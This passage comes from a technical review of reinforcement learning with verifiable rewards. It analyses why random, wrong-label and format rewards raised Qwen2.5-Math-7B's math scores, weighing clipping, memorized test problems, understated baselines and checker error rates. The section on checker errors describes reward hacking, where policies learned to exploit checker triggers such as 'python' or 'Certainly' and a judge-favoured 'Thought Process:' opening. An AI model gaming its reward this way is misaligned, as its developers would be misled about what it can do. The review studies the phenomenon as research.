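| Format | Putting anything in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 | 47% |

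The 74% for random rewards depends on when accuracy is measured, because random rewards work slowly. At step 150, accuracy was 65.0% with random rewards and 78.2% with correct ones, which makes the share 54%. Lambert, a co-author, gave earlier figures from the same project in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. There, the gains were 15.8 points with random rewards and 24.6 with correct ones, or a share of 64%. The format reward's gain was 19.8 points in that account and 13.8 in the paper, so differences of a few points between rewards probably mean little.

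In their training appendix, Shao and colleagues report setting the weight of the KL penalty to zero, on the grounds that drift matters less when a program checks the answers, that the penalty would complicate the analysis, and that other researchers had found better performance without it. This left only implicit anchors: clipping, on-policy sampling, a small learning rate and a fairly short run. Clipping was active because the policy took eight updates on each batch of responses, and Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to it.

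Rewarding responses at random with probability 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001 eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, and only a probability of zero left the model unchanged. At 0.001, about one prompt in 63 has a rewarded response among its 16, and the other prompts contribute nothing to the update.

The wrong-label reward can still teach useful behavior, so it is a much milder test than rewarding every incorrect answer. Shao and colleagues took the starting model's most common answer to each training question, kept only the questions on which that answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched it. To earn the reward, a response has to reach a definite answer that the checker can read, so the reward also teaches format. They add that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so mostly sound reasoning can earn a reward.

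### Other models and newer problems

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models outside the Qwen2.5-Math line. The comparison below includes OLMo2-7B, an Allen Institute for AI model with public training data.

| Starting model | Accuracy before training | Gain, correct reward | Gain, random reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 29.1 | 21.4 | 74% |
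| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 34.4 | 16 to 17 | about 48% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | about 7 | below zero | none |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 15.5 | 0.4 at most | 3% at most |

The reward, the algorithm and the implicit anchors were the same in every row, so the difference must come from the starting model. Models from the same family usually behaved alike, and Shao and colleagues suspect this is because they share pretraining data. Smaller models benefited less from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, began to improve only after about 100 steps.

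Shao and colleagues found the same divide when they tried two published methods that need little supervision. One rewards agreement with the policy's own majority vote on the test questions, and the other trains on a single labeled example. Both worked on Qwen models but rarely helped other models. A lack of improvement doesn't always mean that a model lacks ability, though. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained with RL, barely improved under any reward, including the correct one.

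Random rewards also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much less on recent problems. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school contest, correct rewards raised accuracy by 15.3 points and random rewards by 10.2, or 67% as much. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than all the models, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each contest has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may be noise. Even so, a general improvement in mathematics should have carried over better to the 2025 contest.

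### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does and the other models don't, and found what they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, the untrained model writes a Python program and then the program's output, although it has no way to run the code. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program and gave the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. It then converted the result to 3√13.

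The untrained model was right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Every weak or spurious reward raised the frequency of code to about 90% or more. Most did so within 15 steps, while random rewards took longer and ended at 95.6%. Correct rewards also raised code use at first, but it fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

To trace the improvement in the random-reward run, the table groups the 500 test questions by how the model answered them before training and at step 150. The counts of correct answers follow from the published percentages.

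| Before training | After training | Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code | Words | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Words | Code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Words | Words | 33 | 15 | 31 |

With random rewards, the model gained 78 correct answers overall, and 64 of them (82%) came from questions on which it switched from words to code. It got slightly worse on questions where it had used code all along, so the random rewards mostly helped by making it use code more often and did not improve its skill with code.

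Such a correlation could mislead, so Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of inducing code directly. Forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training, a gain 70% as large as the one from random rewards. The same opening lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and from 41.6% to 22.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" raised accuracy at least as much as the prompt did for the Qwen2.5-Math models, but did little for the others.

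Code explains only part of the gains. When responses also had to avoid Python to earn the format reward, its gain disappeared, as the code explanation predicts. But the wrong-label reward with the same restriction still produced its full gain on MATH-500, and a smaller one on harder contests. Rewarding responses for avoiding repetition also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, which tend to get stuck in loops. Such rewards may be able to amplify any behavior that correlates with correct answers.

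Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, fits the account less well. It already used code in 92.2% of its answers, and was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Averaged over the rewards that changed its approach, nearly all of its improvement came from questions on which it stopped using code. Random rewards did not reduce its use of code, so its gain of 16 or 17 points under them needs another explanation.

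### Memorized test problems

A model can also score well because it has seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether they could supply the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of MATH-500, and it gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, released after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

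In the other results, higher completion rates also go with larger gains from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 AIME problems and none from 2025, and random rewards had helped it much more on the 2024 contest. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of MATH-500, between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama, and the share of the correct-reward gain that it got from random rewards also falls between theirs. These are only a few data points, and the models differ in many ways besides how much they memorized.

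For a test that no model could have memorized, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from integers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five calculation steps each, and separately on 700 with ten, and held back 300 of each kind for testing. The answers are long decimals, which a model almost never gets exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, it was

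r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer that misses 100 by 0.1 earns about 0.95.

With correct rewards, the policy improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve performance. Wu and colleagues also ran a harsher test than the wrong-label reward, giving a reward of 1 for any incorrect answer and 0 for a correct one, and performance collapsed quickly. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, except that it never exceeded its own best of 16, even with correct rewards.

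Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come mainly from contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. They reason that if strong mathematical ability were the cause, random rewards should have helped on the new arithmetic problems too. The evidence for contamination is strong, but this inference is too strong, because multi-step decimal arithmetic differs from contest problems in more ways than being new. Writing Python may help a model organize a contest problem but do little for a long sum, since a model that can't run its code still has to do every calculation itself. The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve arithmetic, but it doesn't show how much of the MATH-500 gain came from remembered answers and how much from a better approach.

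Some of Qwen's behavior looks more like a remembered method than a remembered answer. Shao and colleagues asked it to convert 999 to base six, a MATH-500 question, and it wrote a program that gave 4323 instead of 4343. When they changed the number to 1000, it wrote nearly the same program and got the right answer, which it could not have copied from the original solution. When they asked the original question in unfamiliar words, it wrote no code. Lambert's explanation in Interconnects is that Qwen may have trained on problems with the same wording as the test but different numbers. The word-for-word completions suggest that it also saw many of the originals.

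Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. They first tracked perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong labels, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the question. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. Learning to reason better would not obviously make a model worse at predicting the questions.

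Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, a layer at a time, to see which layers restored the trained model's correct answers. The feed-forward parts of the layers restored more than the attention parts did. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21. They infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could strengthen or weaken performance on contaminated problems by scaling particular neurons in this circuit.

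The intervention is good evidence that these neurons matter, but whether the circuit counts as memorization depends partly on how leaked questions are defined. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which would also be true of a question it had learned to reason through. Recovery was high in earlier layers too, so the case for singling out layers 18 to 20 rests on where recovery ends and on a second measure that starts to rise there. Their control on LiveMathBench is more informative. Accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. That small gain can't have come from information in the reward or, as far as anyone can tell, from memory of the test.

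Some evidence supports a broader effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which also studies clipping under random rewards, reports that none of its training datasets appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, though this doesn't rule out that the model memorized the test problems. Outside Qwen, a supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, which uses Python badly, gained 8.9 points from the format reward and 5.5 from wrong labels when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from answers containing Python. On synthetic five-step arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues saw small, unstable gains from spurious rewards. They attributed these gains to format, and the gains faded on ten-step problems.

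### Understated starting scores

Some reported gains are in doubt because the starting model's score may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely discussed papers on RL for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official results and standardized evaluations of the same models. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when properly evaluated. The likely causes were prompts that didn't elicit the expected format, programs that misread answers, unsuitable sampling temperatures, and length limits that cut answers short.

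A weakness of their comparison is that they relied on published numbers and didn't re-evaluate the trained models, so a more generous evaluation might have raised those models' scores too. Some of the official results also came from prompts with worked examples. They concede that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that training that improves reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt.

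In an appendix, Shao and colleagues report that untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 61.6% and 63.2% on MATH-500 with other researchers' prompts, instead of 49.4%. With a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, it scored 68.8%. Not every irrelevant prompt helped, so this one was a lucky find, but it brought the untrained model within two points of the score it reached after 300 steps of training on random rewards.

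The share of the gain that random rewards appear to reproduce depends on the starting score. In the table, the final scores stay at 78.5% with correct rewards and 70.8% with random ones, and only the baseline varies.

| Prompt for the untrained model | Starting score | Gain, correct reward | Gain, random reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 29.1 | 21.4 | 74% |
| Prompt from another RL project | 63.2% | 15.3 | 7.6 | 50% |
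| Forced to begin with Python | 64.4% | 14.1 | 6.4 | 45% |
| Filler text | 68.8% | 9.7 | 2.0 | 21% |

Mixing prompts in this way gives only a rough comparison, since the trained models might also have scored higher with a better prompt. But training with three of the prompts led to similar final accuracy, which suggests that much of the early improvement makes up for a poor prompt. Wu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Qwen's base models had not been instruction-tuned on such dialogues, and they did markedly worse with the template than without it. Much of the apparent gain from RL brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it could reach with no template.

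The effect of answer format is harder to measure. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) took released models that other groups had trained on correct rewards and scored the same outputs twice. The first scoring used answer-reading programs from public code, some of which look only in the answer box. The second used one program that accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere. Asked about a runner's speed, one model replied "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before training and put B in a box afterward, so a program that reads only boxes marked the first answer wrong. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, four before-and-after pairs of 7-billion-parameter models showed an average gain of 22.5 points under the first scoring and 4.0 under the second. By this measure, 82% of the gain was format. A 32-billion-parameter pair from a different training recipe showed almost no format effect.

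On MATH-500, though, Lyu found almost no gain of this kind, because trained and untrained models alike already boxed nearly every answer they stated. Moving finished answers into the box therefore can't explain much of the improvement, but producing a readable answer more often might. Under the default prompt, the program could read an answer in 78.9% of untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses. If the unreadable responses had been right as often as the readable ones, accuracy would have been 62.6% instead of 49.4%. That 13.2-point difference is close to the 13.8 points that training with the format reward added. The match may be partly luck, since responses that run on without an answer probably concern harder questions, and the filler prompt reached 68.8% accuracy with only 84.1% of its responses readable.

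### What the gains imply about anchoring

The critics disagree about whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a useful method, already had the answers, or was just given a bad prompt, but they all attribute the higher score to the starting model. Shao and colleagues have moved in the same direction. In the 2025 version of their abstract, they wrote of eliciting "strong mathematical reasoning" in certain models. In the February 2026 revision, they kept that phrase but added that large gains from random rewards can arise without "genuine capability improvements".

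Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved because training moved it away from its starting point, so the gain doesn't show that an anchor produced it. A perfect anchor would have left the model at 49.4%. Under random rewards, the standard objective's optimum is the starting model, so a strong enough KL penalty should remove the gain, and researchers could test this. Implicit anchors may have kept hundreds of steps of noise from damaging the model, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct had the same anchors and got worse.

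Shao and colleagues don't report how far their policies moved in KL divergence. Wu and colleagues offer a partial substitute by comparing the wording of answers before and after training, on a scale where 1 means identical. For MATH-500, the overlap was 0.60 with random rewards and 0.56 with correct ones, so the policy trained on random rewards stayed slightly closer to its starting point. For ten-step arithmetic, the overlap with random rewards was only 0.25, and the answers got no better. These figures also depend on the starting model's uncertainty, since a model that gives one answer a high probability will repeat it after almost any training.

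Researchers can use a random reward as a control to measure what a reward contributes. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends routinely including random-reward runs and testing on several model families, much as Li and colleagues recommend wrong-reward runs for offline RL benchmarks. Measured against the random reward, the correct reward contributed 7.7 points on MATH-500, whatever the true starting score was, and essentially all of the improvement on the newly generated arithmetic.

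## How a reward without information can change a model

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin toss raised its score by more than 20 points, although the simplest theory of noisy rewards predicts no change on average. That theory is fairly accurate for checkers that make random mistakes, but researchers disagree about why it fails for coin tosses. Some point to clipping, which acts as an anchor even when developers remove the KL penalty, and others point to the starting model.

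### The true-positive minus false-positive rule

A checker can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Suppose its mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

where the true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the checker accepts and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference can teach the policy anything. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checker errors and use J for random mistakes of this kind, though they find that the type of error matters more than its rate. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7 and gives 70% of a perfect checker's signal. A coin toss has J = 0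 and gives no average direction. An inverted checker has J = −1 and trains the policy to be wrong.

Real checkers vary widely. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

Random errors should mainly slow learning when there is no KL penalty, but with a penalty they also lower the policy's final accuracy. The optimal policy multiplies the base model's odds of a right answer by e^(J/β), so a checker with J = 0.4 has the same effect as a perfect checker with a β 2.5 times as large. If the base model is right 10% of the time and β is 0.3, the optimal policy is right 76% of the time with a perfect checker but only 30% of the time with J = 0.4.

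GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates the rule. In a large group, the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is J/√(m(1 − m)), where m is the share of responses that the checker accepts. For a question that the policy gets right 10% of the time and a checker with J = 0.6, the gap is 2.5 if all the checker's errors are false negatives and 1.2 if they are all false positives. This may help explain a result that Gupta and Joshi report from code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues. At J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

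### How well the rule holds

The same experiments support the rule's main predictions. Learning slowed when J was positive, stopped when it was zero and reversed when it was negative. Models can also tolerate a lot of random noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves J at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but it learned nothing when they flipped the rewards on 50% of questions.

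Other results don't fit. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. How errors are grouped also matters. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model. Their runs used a KL penalty, a fixed length and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about six points, so some of the damage came from the training setup.

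The rule can also underestimate how well training will work. Zhu and Kang replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers. When every label is wrong, the checker never accepts a right answer, so J cannot be positive. Yet average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was only 9.8 points lower than with correct labels. Shao and colleagues had also seen large gains from wrong labels, which still reward the policy for reaching a definite answer.

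The most serious failures come from errors that the policy can learn to trigger. Suppose a checker's only error is accepting any wrong answer that contains the word "python", and 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain it. J is then 0.99. If training puts the word into every wrong answer, J falls to zero, although the checker hasn't changed. J depends on both the checker and the responses it grades, so a measurement taken before training can become useless.

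Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues ran almost this experiment on arithmetic problems. Accuracy was 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with one that accepted the opening word "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted "python". The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how much reward it gained from it. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it. Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. One policy learned to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs because its judge rewarded such openings. In another experiment, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

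A policy trained on coin-toss rewards can't learn to exploit its reward, because no word or format makes heads more likely.

### Why a finite run still moves

When a coin flip determines which responses are rewarded and which are penalized, a good model's responses in both groups are mostly correct. Shao and colleagues point out that the effects of rewarding and penalizing correct answers therefore cancel on average, so reinforcement of correct answers can't explain how the training changes the model.

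They cancel only on average. In a group of 16 responses with coin-toss rewards, the typical advantage is about 0.97 in size, nearly the same as when a perfect checker accepts half the group. Each update therefore pushes the policy about as hard as real training would, but in a random direction. Over hundreds of updates, the weights take a random walk, and accuracy can rise in one run and fall in another.

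Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a second-order approximation in *Probe with Participation Trophies* to show that a random walk in the weights can even change average behavior. This happens because probabilities don't respond evenly to changes in the weights. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the likelier one a probability of 0.9. Adding 1 to the difference between their scores (the numbers that the model converts into probabilities) raises this to 0.961, while subtracting 1 lowers it to 0.768. The average is 0.864, so equal pushes in both directions make the likelier token less likely on average. In general, the shift may help or hurt, depending on the model and the prompts.

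Noise alone therefore explains why runs differ, but not why most of them improve. Consistent gains need either an algorithm that favors certain directions of change or a model for which many directions lead to better answers.

### The clipping account

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping gives the noise a direction. They split each batch of 1,024 responses into eight groups of 128 and used each group for one update. Clipping can take effect from the second update on. Because each update uses new responses, its coin-toss rewards are independent of how the policy has already moved.

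Take a position where the policy that wrote the batch gave one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and let the clipping limit ε be 0.2. As before, ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was written. Coin tosses make upward and downward pushes on a token equally likely, but clipping can remove some of them, which gives three cases:

- If ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, upward and downward pushes cancel on average.
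- If ρ is above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes, so the token's probability falls on average.
- If ρ is below 0.8, clipping removes the downward pushes, so it rises on average.

Clipping thus pulls the policy back toward the version that wrote the batch, even though the reward is pure noise.

For the more likely token, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so this token never reaches its upper limit, and clipping never stops updates from raising its probability. The rarer token's limits are 0.08 and 0.12, so it reaches the upper one after rising only two percentage points. Shao and colleagues use a similar example, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.02, to argue that clipping favors what the model already does often.

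With only two tokens, a rise in one is a fall in the other, so the effects have to be added:

| Likelier token's current probability | Effect of its own limits | Effect of the rarer token's limits | Average push on the likelier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.72 | up | up | up, twice as strong |
| 0.72 to 0.88 | none | up | up |
| 0.88 to 0.92 | none | none | none |
| above 0.92 | none | down | down |

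The pull works in both directions, but it is stronger upward. If the first update raises or lowers the difference between the tokens' scores by 0.5, the more likely token's probability becomes 0.937 or 0.845, both outside the neutral range. A probability p responds to a change in scores in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.059 in the first case and 0.131 in the second, so the upward pull from 0.845 is 2.2 times as strong as the downward pull from 0.937. The next batch sets new limits around the new policy, so small gains for the more likely token can add up.

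This effect should occur in any model. It raises accuracy only if the model's most common behavior is also a good one, as writing Python was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Removing clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code and, in two other setups, changed the batch sizes so that the policy made only one update per batch, which keeps ρ at 1. With clipping, random rewards raised the average probability of the sampled tokens, the use of Python and the score on MATH-500. In the main comparison, none of the runs without clipping reproduced these increases within 650 steps.

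Repeating the experiment with other random seeds made the result less clear. The runs with one update per batch stayed within a stable range, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they may have had too little training. Switching clipping off in the code avoids that problem. Those runs were extremely erratic, so clipping may have made the gain more dependable, but several of them reached high accuracy without it.

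In 2025, Shao and colleagues called their account a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they more firmly present clipping bias as the explanation, writing that it "can amplify high-prior behaviors learned during pretraining".

### Entropy and misassigned rewards

*Exploration vs Exploitation*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, argues that clipping bias is too small to teach the model anything. In its experiment training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with settings modeled on those of Shao and colleagues, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. By the paper's calculation, the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping under these settings.

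That calculation compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, while the correction can push repeatedly in the same direction. In a simple random walk, noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, while a steady push grows in proportion to the number of updates. A push one seventeenth as large as the noise would catch up after about 300 updates. The correction is probably not that steady, but the 17-to-1 ratio alone doesn't show that it is too small to matter.

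The paper's experiments are a stronger objection to the clipping account. Across repeated runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, which is roughly the opposite of what that account predicts.

The paper finds that clipping instead lowers entropy. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across responses, so it is low when the policy nearly always responds in the same way. With random rewards, entropy fell steadily when clipping was on and rose when it was off. By the paper's calculation for a choice between two tokens, random rewards without clipping lower entropy if the likelier token has a probability below 0.824. They raise it if the probability is higher, so a confident model can become less confident.

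Lower entropy doesn't by itself improve accuracy, which rose in some runs where entropy fell and in others where entropy rose. Concentrating probability on common responses helps when those responses are right. When the authors trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME contests, accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data with little improvement. They also show a run in which the policy converged on a narrow set of responses that was no better.

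To explain who benefits, the paper counts misassigned rewards. Suppose n of the G responses in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct responses together score above the group's average by n(G − n)/G. Coin tosses reduce that total by an amount with

mean = n(G − n)/G and variance = n(G − n)/(4G)

In a group of 16, the mean loss falls from 4 when half the responses are correct to 0.94 when 15 are correct, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.48. This fits the observation that accuracy fluctuates less during training when the model starts out strong. In strong models, more of the loss also comes from correct responses that get no reward, and less from incorrect responses that get one.

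The account explains why noise does less damage to a strong model, but something else must make the model better. The mean loss equals the entire signal that accurate rewards would have supplied, so on average no signal is left, however strong the model is. The formula also gives the same result for 1 correct response out of 16 as for 15.

### Llama, QwQ and other algorithms

*Exploration vs Exploitation* also tests models outside the Qwen2.5-Math line, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. With clipping, random rewards improved this model about as much as they improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 when the gradients exploded. On the AIME training problems, it and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, both improved steadily at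 first. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not improve as much on easier problems.

The results show that gains from random rewards are not limited to Qwen2.5-Math. They are weaker evidence against memorization, because the paper reports signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the distilled Llama model's base and its teacher. The distilled model also differs greatly from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which got worse in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Because the distilled model writes long chains of reasoning, it may have gained partly by finishing more answers within the length limit.

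Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REBEL. RLOO and REBEL follow the true gradient of the average reward more closely than the other two do. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses and doesn't clip, and REBEL fits changes in the responses' log probabilities to differences in reward. With RLOO and REBEL, accuracy stayed flat when the rewards were random and rose when they were correct. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed accuracy considerably, but the direction varied. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

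They then tested GRPO without a language model, on a bandit with two equally good arms. The policy drifted toward whichever arm it had preferred at the start, while a plain policy gradient showed no such preference. A bandit has no hidden knowledge to bring out, so the drift must come from the algorithm. Dividing by the standard deviation can't cause it alone, because random advantages still average zero afterward. Clipping is therefore the most likely cause.

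Oertell and colleagues' results therefore support the clipping account's claim that GRPO favors outputs that were already likely, but undermine its claim that this preference improves the model. GRPO does seem to have the preference, but on a real model it was too weak or too unhelpful to produce a reliable gain.

### Two models trained on the same responses

The strongest evidence that the starting model matters comes from an experiment that held the responses and rewards fixed. Mao and colleagues used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of main pretraining and one trained on another 5 billion tokens in mid-training, a phase with more carefully chosen data that included school-style word problems. Each version wrote a set of answers to generated arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned rewards by coin toss. They then trained each version on each set, with 16 runs of 500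 updates per combination.

| Responses written by | Model trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain in points | Mean final accuracy | Best final accuracy of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 27.2% | 57.0% |

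Within each pair of rows, the same right answers went unrewarded and the same wrong answers were rewarded, so the number of misassigned rewards can't explain why the later version gained more. It may still explain part of the difference between the two sets of responses.

The best runs differ widely from the means. Training on the earlier version's responses took the later version to 80.0% in one run, but to only 18.0% on average. Picking the best run also adds information that the reward lacked, because identifying that run requires the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of N runs can add at most log₂ N bits of such information, or four bits for 16 runs, but they note that a single bit can separate an excellent run from a poor one.

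The gains were larger when each model trained on its own fresh responses. Over eight runs, the mean gain from random rewards was 4.3 points for the earlier version and 26.8 for the later one. Four of the later version's runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, which implies that the other four averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they began. A typical run improved either a lot or hardly at all, so almost none had a gain near the mean.

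Correct rewards, by contrast, raised the earlier version's score by 79.5 points on average, so it could learn from a checker even though random rewards helped it little. A much earlier version, after 34 billion tokens, gained less than a point from either kind of reward. Mao and colleagues call these three stages, from earliest to latest, dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). The last stage was not stable. Across twelve mid-training versions, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

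### What the prompt contributes

The prompts matter as well. Using a version of OLMo-2 from later in mid-training, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, so that there was nothing to solve. In one condition they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and end with a number, and in the other they made the whole prompt random. The model started at 20.5% on real test problems. The best of 32 runs with the instruction reached 68.5%, while every measurement in every run without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

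The 68.5% is again a best result and a poor guide to a typical run, but both conditions had the same number of runs. The instruction evidently made the model produce reasoning in the right form, and random updates sometimes strengthened this behavior. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also cite experiments by Clay and colleagues in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math with mathematical prompts. With prompts from ordinary chats, its accuracy hardly changed on MATH and fell on the AMC contest problems.

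Mao and colleagues describe models as differing in reachability, the highest average performance that training can reach from a model within a fixed budget and using only permitted methods. If those methods never consult the correct answers, any gain must come from the model and its prompts. Mao and colleagues prove that when rewards are independent coin tosses, replacing the answer checker with any other would not change the distribution of training runs.

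Reachability can be measured, but it doesn't explain the mechanism. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be learning to combine skills it already has, or may only be learning a more reliable way to produce answers. Their problems were newly generated, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers, but the training and test problems could share templates, and mid-training had included similar material.

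### Which accounts depend on an anchor

The clipping account is the only one in which an anchor directly helps raise accuracy. This anchor ties the policy to the version that generated the latest batch, which changes as training proceeds. The anchor pulls unevenly, and this improves accuracy by moving the policy away from the starting model. A KL penalty measured from the starting model would work against the improvement.

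The entropy account also relies on clipping, but the outcome depends on the starting model, because narrowing the range of responses helps only if the common ones are good. The account based on misassigned rewards depends on how accurate the starting model is, and reachability depends on the starting model and its prompts. Both can produce a gain without an anchor.

Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unsettled, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The evidence still points to the starting model as the main cause. Some models improved without clipping, and others got worse even when it was used. In the experiment with shared responses, the later OLMo-2 version also improved on a fixed set of answers written by another model, so the gain didn't require on-policy sampling either. Clipping probably affects how often a run succeeds and how stable it is, but the starting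 model determines whether random updates have anything useful to strengthen.

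## Limits on drift that remain without a KL penalty

Setting β to zero removes the KL penalty, but other factors still limit how far training can move a model, including clipping and on-policy sampling. On-policy sampling is probably the most important, because training a policy only on its own responses can reinforce only what it already produces. This does a lot to protect skills that the training prompts don't exercise. It protects much less against a flawed reward, and in strong models the content of the reward visibly affects behavior.

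### Training on the policy's own responses

If a run samples 1,600 responses to a prompt, a response with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.16% chance of appearing even once. Rare responses also get a smaller push on average. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, from which the policy computes its probability. A formula that Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) derive in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* for single tokens then simplifies to

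expected change in the score of y = η · π(y) · (A(y) − average A)

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage and the average is over the policy's own responses. With equal advantages, a response that the policy gives 10% of the time gets 100,000 times the push of a one-in-a-million response.

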